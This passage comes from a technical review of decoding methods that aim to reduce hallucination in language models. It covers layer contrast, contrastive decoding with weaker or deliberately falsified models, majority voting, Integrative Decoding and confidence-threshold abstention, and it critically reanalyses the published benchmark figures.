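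*SLED* (Zhang, 2024) contrasts the final layer with earlier ones to estimate which way the logits should move. As Hashimoto and colleagues describe it, the decoder then takes a small step in that direction for the top few tokens, much as training adjusts a network in small steps. SLED reportedly improves on existing decoders by up to 20%, on tests that include both multiple choice and open generation. A related method, *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025), fits a straight line to each token's logits across the layers and uses the trend to adjust the final probabilities. It gained up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA.

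Neither approach can supply a fact that the model leaves out. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) gives the example of whether Josh Blue, a comedian with a disability, could take part in the Paralympics. With both greedy decoding and SLED, the model correctly wrote that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but concluded that Blue could not take part.

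Yu and colleagues contrast the model with a damaged copy of itself instead of with an early layer's unfinished predictions. They remove a few middle layers, choosing those whose removal most hurts performance on TruthfulQA, and run the remaining layers through to the last. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the damaged copy's predictions had an entropy of 2.27, close to the full model's 1.37. On average, 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early layer. The damaged copy is a much better comparison because its top candidates are at least of the same kind as the full model's.

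Yu and colleagues' method, PruneCD, raised the combined TruthfulQA score from 37.3 to 79.0 and the TriviaQA score by half a point. Part of the TruthfulQA gain comes from refusals. The model often wrote "I have no comment" and then briefly explained why it was uncertain, and the judges can count such a reply as both truthful and informative. Yu and colleagues multiply average truthfulness by average informativeness, whereas Chuang and colleagues count the answers that are both, so the two papers' combined scores aren't comparable.

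*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) damages the model by blocking its attention, which lets a layer use information from earlier tokens. One run hides punctuation from the first few layers, and another hides meaningful words from the middle layers. Llama 2 7B normally answers "baseball" when asked for the most popular sport in Japan, but answers "sumo" when its attention is blocked. Subtracting the damaged prediction from the normal one then favours baseball.

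LayerCake has by far the largest reported gain on TriviaQA, from 41.1% to 51.1% in "exact match". F1, which gives partial credit for shared words and penalises extra ones, rose only from 40.1 to 45.5. A true exact match always has an F1 of 1, so the average exact match can't be higher than the average F1. The paper's "exact match" must therefore be a looser measure, perhaps whether the right answer appears anywhere in the output. Longer outputs would then be more likely to score, so the five-point gain in F1 is the safer figure.

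Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's contrast but choose the early layer by attention. One of their rules takes the layer whose attention is concentrated on the fewest tokens, and on LLaMA-7B it raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8. They tested only multiple choice and followed DoLa's evaluation protocol, so their scores may have the same length bias. Their results for Mistral 7B suggest that they do. DoLa and all three attention rules scored between 56.3 and 56.4 on MC2, compared with 48.0 for ordinary decoding, although the four methods drew their early layers from different halves of the model. If the gain came from finding the layer at which facts emerge, the choice of layer should have affected the scores. Da Silva and colleagues had found no gain for Mistral with the softmax in place.

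The successors' evaluations compare as follows:

| Method | Multiple-choice scoring | Free answers tested | TriviaQA, greedy → method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer entropy | Probably with softmax | Yes | 44.4 → 46.9 |
| SLED | Its own protocol | Yes | 41.1 → 42.3 |
| PruneCD | Probably with softmax | Yes | 67.0 → 67.5 |
| LayerCake | SLED's protocol | Short answers | 41.1 → 51.1 |
| Attention-guided choice | DoLa's protocol | No | – |

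(The models differ between rows, and SLED's TriviaQA figure comes from the *LayerCake* experiments. "Probably" means that DoLa's MC2 score did not rise in that paper's own comparison, as it usually does without the softmax.)

Differences in scoring can be larger than the effects under study. With greedy decoding, Llama 2 7B scores 60.4 on MC2 under SLED's protocol, compared with 43 in the re-test. Gains reported in different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each was computed.

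### What a correction would show about the model

If DoLa changed a false "Seattle" to a true "Olympia" under greedy decoding, with no help from scoring or penalties, it would repair an error of the distribution. In the Washington example, "Olympia" was already second in the final distribution, and the early layer, which was further from the truth than the final one, was used only to lower the score of "Seattle". The repair therefore would not show that the truth was in the early layers and got lost in later ones.

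With DoLa's cut-off at $\alpha = 0.1$, a token can be chosen only if the final layer gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability. In Gekhman and colleagues' example of the Volvo bus, the threshold would be about 0.076. The right answer had a probability of only 0.012, so DoLa could not produce it, however much information about it the internal states contained.

A correction would therefore show that the true claim was already a close competitor and that its growth through the layers helped distinguish it from the false one. Even that conclusion requires a comparison with an arbitrary early layer, which Chuang and colleagues ran on FACTOR. Randomly chosen layers made the three larger LLaMA models less accurate than ordinary decoding, while DoLa's choices made them more accurate. For LLaMA-7B, random layers also improved accuracy, by 1 to 2 points compared with nearly 4 for DoLa.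 The results for the larger models are some of the best evidence that their layers carry a usable signal, since the scores included the softmax.

DoLa cannot correct most confident errors, because it cannot replace a token with a probability above 0.91. Huang and colleagues tested a layer contrast of adjustable strength on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers, in 24 configurations. Among the settings that preserved at least 97% of the right answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than they made wrong. One setting for Mistral-7B corrected three errors but made six right answers wrong. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, subtracting the raw scores of layer 35 preserved only 1% of the right answers, which DoLa's probability cut-off would have prevented.

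Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the intermediate layers' predictions about rare facts have not settled, so subtracting them mostly adds noise. Their test also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Where confident answers are usually right, the same settings would spoil more answers than they correct.

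## Contrasting a strong model with a weaker one

DoLa took its subtraction and its plausibility cut-off from an earlier method that compares two separate models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large model, which they call the expert, with a small one from the same family, the amateur. In their main experiments they also restricted how much of the preceding text the weak model could see, which makes its predictions less coherent. The decoder sets the cut-off at a tenth of the strong model's top probability and scores the remaining tokens by

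$$\text{score}(v) = \log P_{\text{strong}}(v) - \log P_{\text{weak}}(v)$$

Contrastive decoding uses DoLa's score with a smaller model in place of the early layer. It can change the ranking of tokens, so in principle it can correct an error in the learned distribution.

### A method for better prose

Li and colleagues aimed to generate fluent text that stays on topic. Small models produce more repetitive and off-topic text than large ones, so subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's should remove faults that the two share. In one biographical sentence, the large model gives a higher probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" than to "1961", a correct continuation with a probability of only 0.1. After the subtraction, "1961" scores highest.

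They tested the method on news, Wikipedia and fiction, with strong models of up to 13 billion parameters. When human judges were asked which text was more coherent, they chose the method's 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling's. The method also had the best scores on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing.

Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which Su helped to invent. Contrastive search uses a single model and penalises tokens that resemble earlier parts of the text. Judges preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons, although contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE. Neither study checked whether the text was true.

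### When both models know the answer

A token can score low because it is an error the weaker model tends to make, or because it is so obviously right that both models predict it. Li and colleagues give the example of "unicorn", which their models split into two tokens. After the first half, both models give the second half a probability near 0.99, so its score is almost zero. It is still chosen because the cut-off excludes every other token as too improbable.

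This protection disappears when the strong model is slightly less sure. Suppose both models know the capital of Washington State, but the strong one gives Seattle somewhat more probability than the weak one does:

| | Olympia | Seattle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Weak model | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Strong divided by weak | 0.98 | 10 |
| Weighted form, β = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Weighted form, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

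The cut-off is 0.088, so Seattle narrowly passes. Its ratio is ten times Olympia's, so the decoder outputs "Seattle" even though both models give Olympia, the right answer, a much higher probability.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a weighted form that keeps more of the strong model's own opinion. With $s$ for a token's logit, the score is

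$$(1+\beta)\,s_{\text{strong}} - \beta\,s_{\text{weak}}$$

which amounts to multiplying the strong model's probability by the ratio raised to the power $\beta$:

$$P(v) \propto P_{\text{strong}}(v)\left(\frac{P_{\text{strong}}(v)}{P_{\text{weak}}(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the original method. With $\beta = 0.5$, Olympia scores $0.88 \times \sqrt{0.98} \approx 0.87$ and Seattle scores $0.10 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so greedy decoding still picks Olympia. Seattle would overtake it at a $\beta$ of about 0.94.

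The weighted form is less safe if the decoder then samples. It raises Seattle's probability from 0.10 to 0.27, so a random draw would give the wrong city more than twice as often.

### Better reasoning, slightly worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis tested LLaMA base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter weak model. The models wrote out their reasoning under greedy decoding. The percentages of correct answers were:

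| Strength of the contrast | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (β = 0) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| β = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The gains were substantial at moderate strength, but at $\beta = 1$ the largest model did worse than with no contrast. The contrast also raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0% when the 65-billion-parameter model answered each problem 20 times and its most common answer was used. It didn't help on a harder set of competition problems, and it gave no consistent gain on GSM8K when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

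The models copied less from the question under the contrast, which may be part of the explanation. They did not get better at arithmetic, and the 65-billion-parameter model's accuracy on simple sums fell slightly, from 58.4% to 57.6%.

Factual recall got worse with the same settings as for reasoning. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 72.2% to 69.9%, and accuracy on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, fell from 60.0% to 57.8%. O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand 100 TriviaQA answers from each decoder that had been marked wrong, and found that about half were right. Correcting for this raises both decoders' scores but leaves the gap at about two points.

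The choice of weak model matters a great deal. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter model lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score to 49.9%, but a copy from 10% of the way through its training raised the score to 57.0%. In tests by Chuang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter weak model also cut LLaMA-65B's GSM8K accuracy, from 51.2% to 44.0%. With weak models as small as 1.3 billion parameters, only the 33-billion-parameter model (which O'Brien and Lewis call 30B) improved, and by only about a point. Chuang and colleagues seem to have used the original, unweighted score, which could explain their much weaker results.

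### Predicting a larger model

The weighted score can be rearranged as

$$s_{\text{strong}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}})$$

It starts from the strong model's logit and continues in the direction in which the logit changed between the weak model and the strong one. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, proved that if each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, the result is exactly the prediction of a larger model, apart from an overall temperature in their version of the score. In the notation used here, that model's size is

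$$\text{size}_{\text{strong}} \times \left(\frac{\text{size}_{\text{strong}}}{\text{size}_{\text{weak}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

For O'Brien and Lewis's models of 65 and 1.5 billion parameters, with $\beta = 0.5$, the equivalent model would have about 430 billion parameters. The original method has no finite equivalent because it corresponds to an infinite $\beta$.

In the Washington example, the weak model makes Olympia 90 times as probable as Seattle, and the strong model makes it 8.8 times as probable. Extrapolating by the same change again ($\beta = 1$) predicts a model that gives Seattle the higher probability. In a real larger model, the ratio would presumably level off well before that, since Seattle isn't the capital.

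Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness". In their example, a question's clues point to bees. Both models give "bees" a high probability, but the larger model gives "invertebrates" more probability than the smaller one does, so contrasting the two ranks "invertebrates" first.

The drop on TriviaQA is evidence against the linear assumption, at least for facts. If contrastive decoding imitated a 430-billion-parameter LLaMA, one would expect it to recall more trivia than the 65-billion-parameter model, but it recalled less.

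The extrapolation account explains why the two models should come from one family. If they differ in training data as well as size, the contrast also exaggerates the difference in data. Chang and colleagues imagine a weak model that mentions Biden more often, relative to Trump, than the strong model does. The contrast would then favour Trump, possibly even in a sentence about a time when Biden was president.

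Their remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, uses models of intermediate size to estimate where each token's probability is levelling off. They train the small model so that subtracting it gives roughly that limit. On FactualityPrompts, which counts names missing from the relevant Wikipedia article, the comparison was:

| Strong model and decoder | Entity error | Distinct word pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
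| Pythia 6.9B, ordinary | 43.3% | 29.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B, contrast | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, asymptotic | 40.0% | 38.8% |
| OPT 6.7B, ordinary | 34.3% | 31.3% |
| OPT 6.7B, contrast | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| OPT 6.7B, asymptotic | 32.3% | 37.0% |

(All six rows use truncated sampling, with a looser threshold in the ordinary rows.)

The plain contrast gave fewer apparent errors and more varied text with Pythia, but with OPT, more variety came with more errors. Chang and colleagues conclude that the linear assumption fits OPT less well. Their own method improved both measures for both families, though it needs models of several sizes from the same family and some extra training.

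### Refusals that count as truthful

The most striking factual results for contrastive decoding come from TruthfulQA. Chuang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as the weak model for three larger LLaMA models. The percentages for ordinary decoding and for the contrast were:

| Strong model | Truthful | Informative | "I have no comment" | Truthful and informative, as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
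| 13B | 38.8 → 55.3 | 93.6 → 80.2 | 6.7 → 20.3 | 32.4 → 44.4 |
| 33B | 62.5 → 81.5 | 69.0 → 45.0 | 38.1 → 62.7 | 31.7 → 36.7 |
| 65B | 50.2 → 75.0 | 84.5 → 57.9 | 19.1 → 44.6 | 34.8 → 43.4 |

The 33-billion-parameter model replied "I have no comment" to most questions, and the judge counts that reply as truthful. The first column alone therefore gives the false impression that the model had learned to avoid half its misconceptions. The paper reports that only 36.7% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative.

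Even 36.7% is probably too high. It is the product of the other two scores, 0.815 × 0.450, and the published figures for the 13- and 65-billion-parameter models are products too. The figures for ordinary decoding and for DoLa are the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. The product is much higher than that percentage when nearly all the uninformative answers are truthful, as refusals are.

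The share of answers that were both truthful and informative can be estimated. It must be at least the truthful share plus the informative share minus 100%, and in all eight of the paper's rows for ordinary decoding and DoLa it is within one point of that minimum. If the same holds for the contrast, the share was about 36% for the 13-billion-parameter model, 27% for the 33-billion one and 33% for the 65-billion one. By this estimate, the contrast raised the share by a few points for the smallest of the three models and lowered it for the other two.

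The contrast still cut false answers from 37.5% to 18.5% for the 33-billion-parameter model. This is useful if a false answer does more harm than no answer. But the drop comes mostly from the model answering less often, which the false-answer rate alone does not show.

Chuang and colleagues suspect that the refusals arise because the larger model is better at following the prompt's advice to decline when unsure. Suppose the strong model assigns probability 0.45 to a false answer and 0.30 to the refusal, while the weak model assigns them 0.60 and 0.05. The strong-to-weak ratios are 0.75 for the false answer and 6 for the refusal, so the contrast favors the refusal whether or not the strong model has learned the right answer.

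### When the weak model refuses more often

If the contrast exaggerates whatever the stronger model does more of, a weak model that often refuses should make the strong one answer more. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*. They asked the chat versions of Llama 2 for biographies and scored the results with FActScore, which splits each biography into single facts and checks them against a source.

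| Decoding | Requests answered | Facts per answer | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, greedy | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% |
| 70B, greedy | 50.5% | 42.8 | 64.4% |
| 70B contrasted with 7B | 62.2% | 48.7 | 60.3% |
| 7B contrasted with a falsified 7B | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter chat model declines to answer more often than the 70-billion one. Contrasting the two made the larger model answer more requests and make more claims per answer, but a smaller share of those claims were correct. Together, these changes imply that true claims per hundred requests rose from roughly 1,390 to 1,830, and false ones from roughly 770 to 1,200.

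The pattern doesn't always hold. The 13-billion-parameter chat model alone answered 77% of requests, far more than the 7-billion-parameter one, but contrasting the two lowered the rate to 74.2%.

### Training a model to be wrong

The method in the last row of that table, induce-then-contrast decoding, uses a weak model made specifically for the contrast. A small model is a poor choice for subtracting falsehood because it also differs from the large one in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model of the same size to make things up. They had ChatGPT rewrite true statements as false ones, for example by moving a conference from Bangkok to Singapore, and fine-tuned the base model on the results.

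On the biographies, the contrast raised the share of supported facts by 2.5 points, while the number of answers and facts hardly changed. This gain is therefore more likely to be a real correction than any in the TruthfulQA results above. In one biography, greedy decoding gave the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov's birth year as 1904, and the contrast correctly changed it to 1900. When greedy decoding gets a single date wrong, the error is very likely in the learned distribution, so the contrast very likely corrected an error of that kind here.

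The effect is modest, though, at about 570 false facts per hundred requests instead of 620. GPT-4 compared 80 pairs of biographies and rated the one generated with contrastive decoding more factual in 32 pairs and less factual in 17.

The multiple-choice gains on TruthfulQA look much larger. MC1 rose from 37.6% to 46.3% for the 7-billion-parameter chat model and from 39.1% to 58.5% for a Mistral model of the same size. For the 70-billion-parameter model, ordinary contrast with a smaller chat model lowered MC1 from 37.7% to 33.7%. I trust these numbers less than the biography results because the scoring may favour long answers here too. In the same experiments, DoLa raised MC2 by six points while lowering MC1.

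Several other weak models also worked on that test, to different degrees:

| Weak model for the 7B chat model | MC1 |
| --- | --- |
| None (greedy) | 37.6% |
| Same model, told to invent facts | 37.9% |
| Base model, without post-training | 41.8% |
| 1.3B model trained on falsehoods | 43.0% |
| 7B model trained on falsehoods | 46.3% |

Telling the model to make things up hardly helped. Training it on false examples worked better, especially when they were questions and answers, the format of the test, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from penalising false content and how much from penalising the style of ChatGPT's invented answers.

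Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the original model on 3,500 true biographies. The share of supported facts fell from 63.8% to 28.7%, because the fine-tuned model answered 99.5% of requests, including those about people it had learned little about.

Later variants obtain the weaker predictions with fewer resources. *HICD* (2025) disperses the model's own attention to induce errors, and *DHI* (2026) trains the weak model on true text with a modified objective, which removes the need to write false examples. In *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025) subtract the predictions of several weak models at once. They hope to suppress hallucination, among other faults, but the gains they report are in fluency, coherence, diversity and adaptability.

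### Replacing the contrast with noise

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes decoding as an effective tool against hallucination and counts contrastive methods among its examples. The most thorough critical test so far reaches the opposite conclusion, for models that describe images. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, studied methods whose weak side is the same model with a blurred view of the picture or a misleading instruction. They counted captions that mention an object the picture does not contain:

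| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Contrast with the least useful parts of the image | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Cut-off only, no contrast | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The contrast rows include the same cut-off. In five of the six comparisons, adding the contrast to the cut-off made captions worse, and greedy decoding beat every other method. The contrast's apparent benefit over sampling therefore came mainly from removing unlikely tokens.

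Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with random numbers of about the same size. For LLaVA, errors fell from 57.2% to 51.4% when noise replaced the first contrast, and stayed about the same when it replaced the second. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, adding the same constant to every "yes" score gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) or any of the contrasts. The constant contains no information about any picture and only changes how inclined the model is to say yes, much as the LLaMA contrast made the model more inclined to decline.

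These findings don't carry over directly to text. The cut-off alone doesn't change greedy decoding, because the top token always passes it, so O'Brien and Lewis's gains in reasoning under greedy decoding must have come from the subtraction. They also tested the cut-off alone with sampling and voting, and it gave no benefit once there were several answers to vote on. But neither their study nor the TruthfulQA and biography experiments included a random-noise control, so it is hard to say how much of a small factual gain depends on what the weak model predicts.

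### What a correction requires

Suppose the strong model ranks a false token first, with $r$ times the probability of the true one. With the weighted form, the true token overtakes it only if its probability grows from the weak model to the strong one by a factor more than $r^{1/\beta}$ times the false token's, or $r^2$ times at $\beta = 0.5$.

Suppose the strong model gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.30, so that $r$ is 1.67 and the required factor is 2.8. If the weak model gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.10, Olympia's probability triples from the weak model to the strong one while Seattle's stays the same. The scores are then 0.50 for Seattle and $0.30 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.52$ for Olympia, so greedy decoding gives the right answer. If the strong model instead gives Seattle 0.85 and Olympia 0.10, Olympia's probability must grow 72 times as much as Seattle's, so the contrast will leave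 most confident errors uncorrected.

This suggests that the method should do best on facts that the strong model has begun to learn and the weak one has not, particularly where the weak one favours a popular misconception. It should do worst on easy facts, where both models already favour the truth and only some rarer alternative gains probability from the weak model to the strong one. Chang and colleagues found something similar on a science test. The contrast helped when the models were not given the relevant facts, but barely changed the probability of the right answer when they were, which made the questions much easier. The method's poorer result on TriviaQA also fits, since LLaMA-65B already answered most of those questions correctly. But O'Brien and Lewis did not test this directly by separating well-known facts from obscure ones.

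Someone deciding whether to use the method on factual questions can compare greedy decoding with and without the contrast on questions like their own, counting true answers, false answers and refusals separately. If false answers turn into refusals, the contrast has made the model less likely to answer. The results show that the contrast has improved the ranking of claims only if more answers change from false to true than from true to false.

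### Two models for every token

The extra computation depends on the weak model's size. O'Brien and Lewis estimate a 3.25% increase when a 1.5-billion-parameter model is paired with a 65-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues, whose weak model is as large as the strong one, report that generation takes about 1.6 times as long.

In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reduce the delay by having a very small network propose several tokens at a time, which the strong and weak models then check together. For models of about 8 billion parameters, this ran 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as plain contrastive decoding, with the same output distribution. They also found that at 81% of positions, the two models' probabilities for the token that contrastive decoding scored highest differed by less than a factor of 2.7, so the weak model usually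 had very little effect.

The two models must also share a vocabulary, as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) states in its definition of the method. If one model treats "Olympia" as a single token and the other splits it in two, there is no pair of logits to subtract. This requirement and the need for similar training data restrict the method in practice to models of one family, or to a model and an altered copy of itself. The decoder also needs both models' scores for every candidate token, so the method cannot be used with a hosted chatbot that returns only text.

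## Drawing many answers, then choosing one or abstaining

Another way to use extra computation is to ask the model the same question several times and return the answer it gives most often. Researchers call this self-consistency, or majority voting. Unlike contrastive decoding, it needs only the model's text output, so it works with any hosted chatbot whose answers vary between draws.

### Taking the most common claim

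As when estimating a claim's probability, one draws several answers and groups them by meaning, but then returns an answer from the largest group. With enough draws, that answer almost certainly states the claim with the highest probability under the model. Voting therefore removes sampling-induced errors, including those that greedy decoding makes when the true claim's probability is split among several wordings.

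If only two answers are possible, the true one wins the vote this often:

| Draws | True claim at 0.7 | True claim at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 21 | 97% | 3% |

When a model gives a wrong answer more than half the probability, majority voting returns that answer more often than a single draw does. If a model gives Seattle a probability of 0.7 and the correct answer, Olympia, 0.3, a single draw is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote over 11 draws is right less than 10% of the time.

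A true claim with probability 0.3 is much more likely to win a vote if the false answers differ from each other. Suppose 70 false claims share the remaining 0.7 equally. The true claim then wins outright in about 80% of votes with 11 draws, because any one false claim rarely comes up more than once or twice.

This may explain why voting helps more with mathematics than with recall. In O'Brien and Lewis's experiments, voting over 20 attempts raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy on school mathematics by 17 points over greedy decoding. Many chains of reasoning can reach the right number, while faulty ones tend to produce different wrong numbers. On the hard factual questions that Gekhman and colleagues used, voting over 1,000 answers raised accuracy by less than a point, and picking the most probable string among the 1,000 did about as well.

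### Choosing the answer closest to the rest

Voting treats two answers as either the same or different. Minimum Bayes risk selection uses degrees of similarity instead. It returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to all the draws:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u(y, r_j)$$

Here $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the draws, and $u$ measures how good $y$ would be if $r_j$ were the right answer. ("Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss.) If $u$ is 1 when $y$ and $r_j$ make the same claim and 0 otherwise, this is majority voting.

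Suppose ten draws give a general's birth year as 1900 four times, 1904 three times and 1905 three times. Voting returns 1900. If $u$ falls by one point for each year of error, the method returns 1904, because its total distance from the ten draws is 19 years, compared with 23 for 1905 and 27 for 1900. That is sensible for a rough estimate but a poor choice for a form that needs the exact year, since 1900 had the most support.

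Long texts need a measure of partial agreement, because no two biographies make exactly the same claims and every draft would get one vote if votes required an exact match. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) scores a text by the share of its statements that each other draft supports, averaged over those drafts. This is close to minimum Bayes risk. Taken alone, the score favours texts that say little, because a biography stating only one fact that all the drafts support would get the maximum score of 1.

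### Combining several drafts

Choosing the best draft works badly when every draft has some errors. Suppose a text makes 100 claims and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A draft then contains five false claims on average, and the chance that at least one of 16 drafts has no errors is only 9%. A majority vote on each claim would get practically all 100 right.

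Claim-by-claim methods split the drafts into single claims, keep those that other drafts support, and write a new text from them. But drafts cover different points, and a true detail that appears in only one draft gets no more support than an invented one. These methods therefore tend to discard true claims along with false ones.

Integrative Decoding combines drafts without splitting them up:

1. Draw several drafts. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and up to 16 drafts.
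2. For each draft, build a new prompt from the original request, the draft, and an instruction to answer the request again.
3. Run the model on all these prompts in parallel. For each candidate token, add up its log-probabilities across the prompts, and take the token with the highest total.
4. Append that token to every prompt and repeat until the text is finished.

In symbols, with $x$ for the request and $r_j$ for draft $j$, the next token is

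$$y_t = \arg\max_v \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(v \mid x, r_j, x, y_{<t})$$

Cheng and colleagues assume that a model which has just read a draft will favour tokens consistent with the draft's meaning. They note that their method is roughly the reverse of contrastive decoding, because it adds predictions together instead of subtracting them.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so one prompt that yields a very confident prediction can outweigh several that yield hesitant ones. If three prompts each give July a probability of 0.7 and May 0.3, and a fourth gives July 0.01 and May 0.99, the products are about 0.003 for July and 0.027 for May, so the decoder outputs May.

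The experiments tested six post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA answers are about a sentence long, Biographies answers list five achievements for each of 250 computer scientists, and LongFact answers are descriptions that often exceed 1,000 tokens. GPT-4 judged whether the claims were true. Depending on the model, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose by 3.7 to 10 percentage points, accuracy on Biographies rose by 1.1 to 15.4 points, and a score combining accuracy and coverage on LongFact rose by 1.6 to 8.5 points. The paper's abstract gives the gains of the best model on each test.

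Results for Llama 3 8B show how the approaches differ:

| Method | Biographies, claims right | LongFact, claims right | LongFact, recall | Time per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 26.6% | 90.0% | 70.7% | 1 |
| Model picks a whole draft | 27.9% | 89.7% | 71.8% | 9 |
| Best-supported whole draft | 32.8% | 92.5% | 68.0% | 82 |
| New text from selected claims | 34.5% | 91.8% | 47.7% | 71 |
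| Integrative Decoding | 42.0% | 92.2% | 77.7% | 11 |

(Recall is the number of true claims divided by 128. Cheng and colleagues measured times on TruthfulQA with four drafts, relative to greedy decoding.)

The model was poor at picking a draft itself and tended to take whichever came first in the prompt. Writing a new text from selected claims made the long descriptions slightly more accurate but lost a third of the true claims. Integrative Decoding produced roughly 99 true claims and 8 false ones per description, compared with 90 and 10 for greedy decoding, so most of its gain there came from adding true claims.

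How much the method helps depends on what the model has learned. Llama 2 got only 16.2% of the biographical claims right with greedy decoding, and combining drafts raised this to 17.3%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gain grew from 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters to about 10 at 32 and 72 billion. Even after its large improvement, Llama 3 got more than half of its biographical claims wrong. The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with a chatbot that returns only text.

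### A better judge of the same draws

Voting uses only how often a claim appears. Selecting from the 1,000 answers with Gekhman and colleagues' probe instead gave an average relative gain of 12% over greedy decoding, ranging from 4% for Gemma 2 to 17% for Mistral.

A further gain of about 40% could not be achieved because the model never drew the right answers that the probe would have picked.

An even larger loss came from choosing wrongly among the answers the model did draw. On about a fifth of the questions, at least one of the 1,000 answers was right but the probe picked a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those right answers were lucky guesses. If so, the model may contain nothing that distinguishes them from wrong guesses, and a better selection method would need outside information.

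### A rule for saying "I don't know"

A vote always returns an answer, even if 11 draws give 11 different birthdays. A system could abstain instead, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and scoring accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

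$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. At 75% the expected score is zero, and at 60% it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. At $t = 0$ errors cost nothing, as on an ordinary test.

To apply the rule to claim probabilities, a decoder can return the most probable claim if its probability exceeds $t$, and otherwise abstain. With $t = 0.75$:

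| Claim probabilities | Score if it always answers | Score with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympia 0.95, Seattle 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Olympia 0.70, Seattle 0.30 | 1 | 0 (abstains) |
| Seattle 0.60, Olympia 0.30, Spokane 0.10 | −3 | 0 (abstains) |
| 365 dates, 1/365 each | −2.99 on average | 0 (abstains) |
| Seattle 0.95, Olympia 0.05 | −3 | −3 |

The rule raises the total from about −7 to −2 and withholds one right answer. It doesn't prevent the confident error in the last row because it uses only the probability, which is as high for the false answer, Seattle, as for the true answer, Olympia, in the first row. A threshold above 0.95 would withhold both answers.

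The rule also assumes that a claim's probability matches its accuracy, but post-training tends to make the two differ. If the claims that a chatbot repeats in 95% of draws are right only 70% of the time, answering those questions loses an average of 0.2 points per question at $t = 0.75$. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, train a model to state a confidence that matches the agreement among its own sampled answers. This training could make the stated confidence accurately reflect the model's consistency, but it would also reward high confidence in false claims that the model makes consistently.

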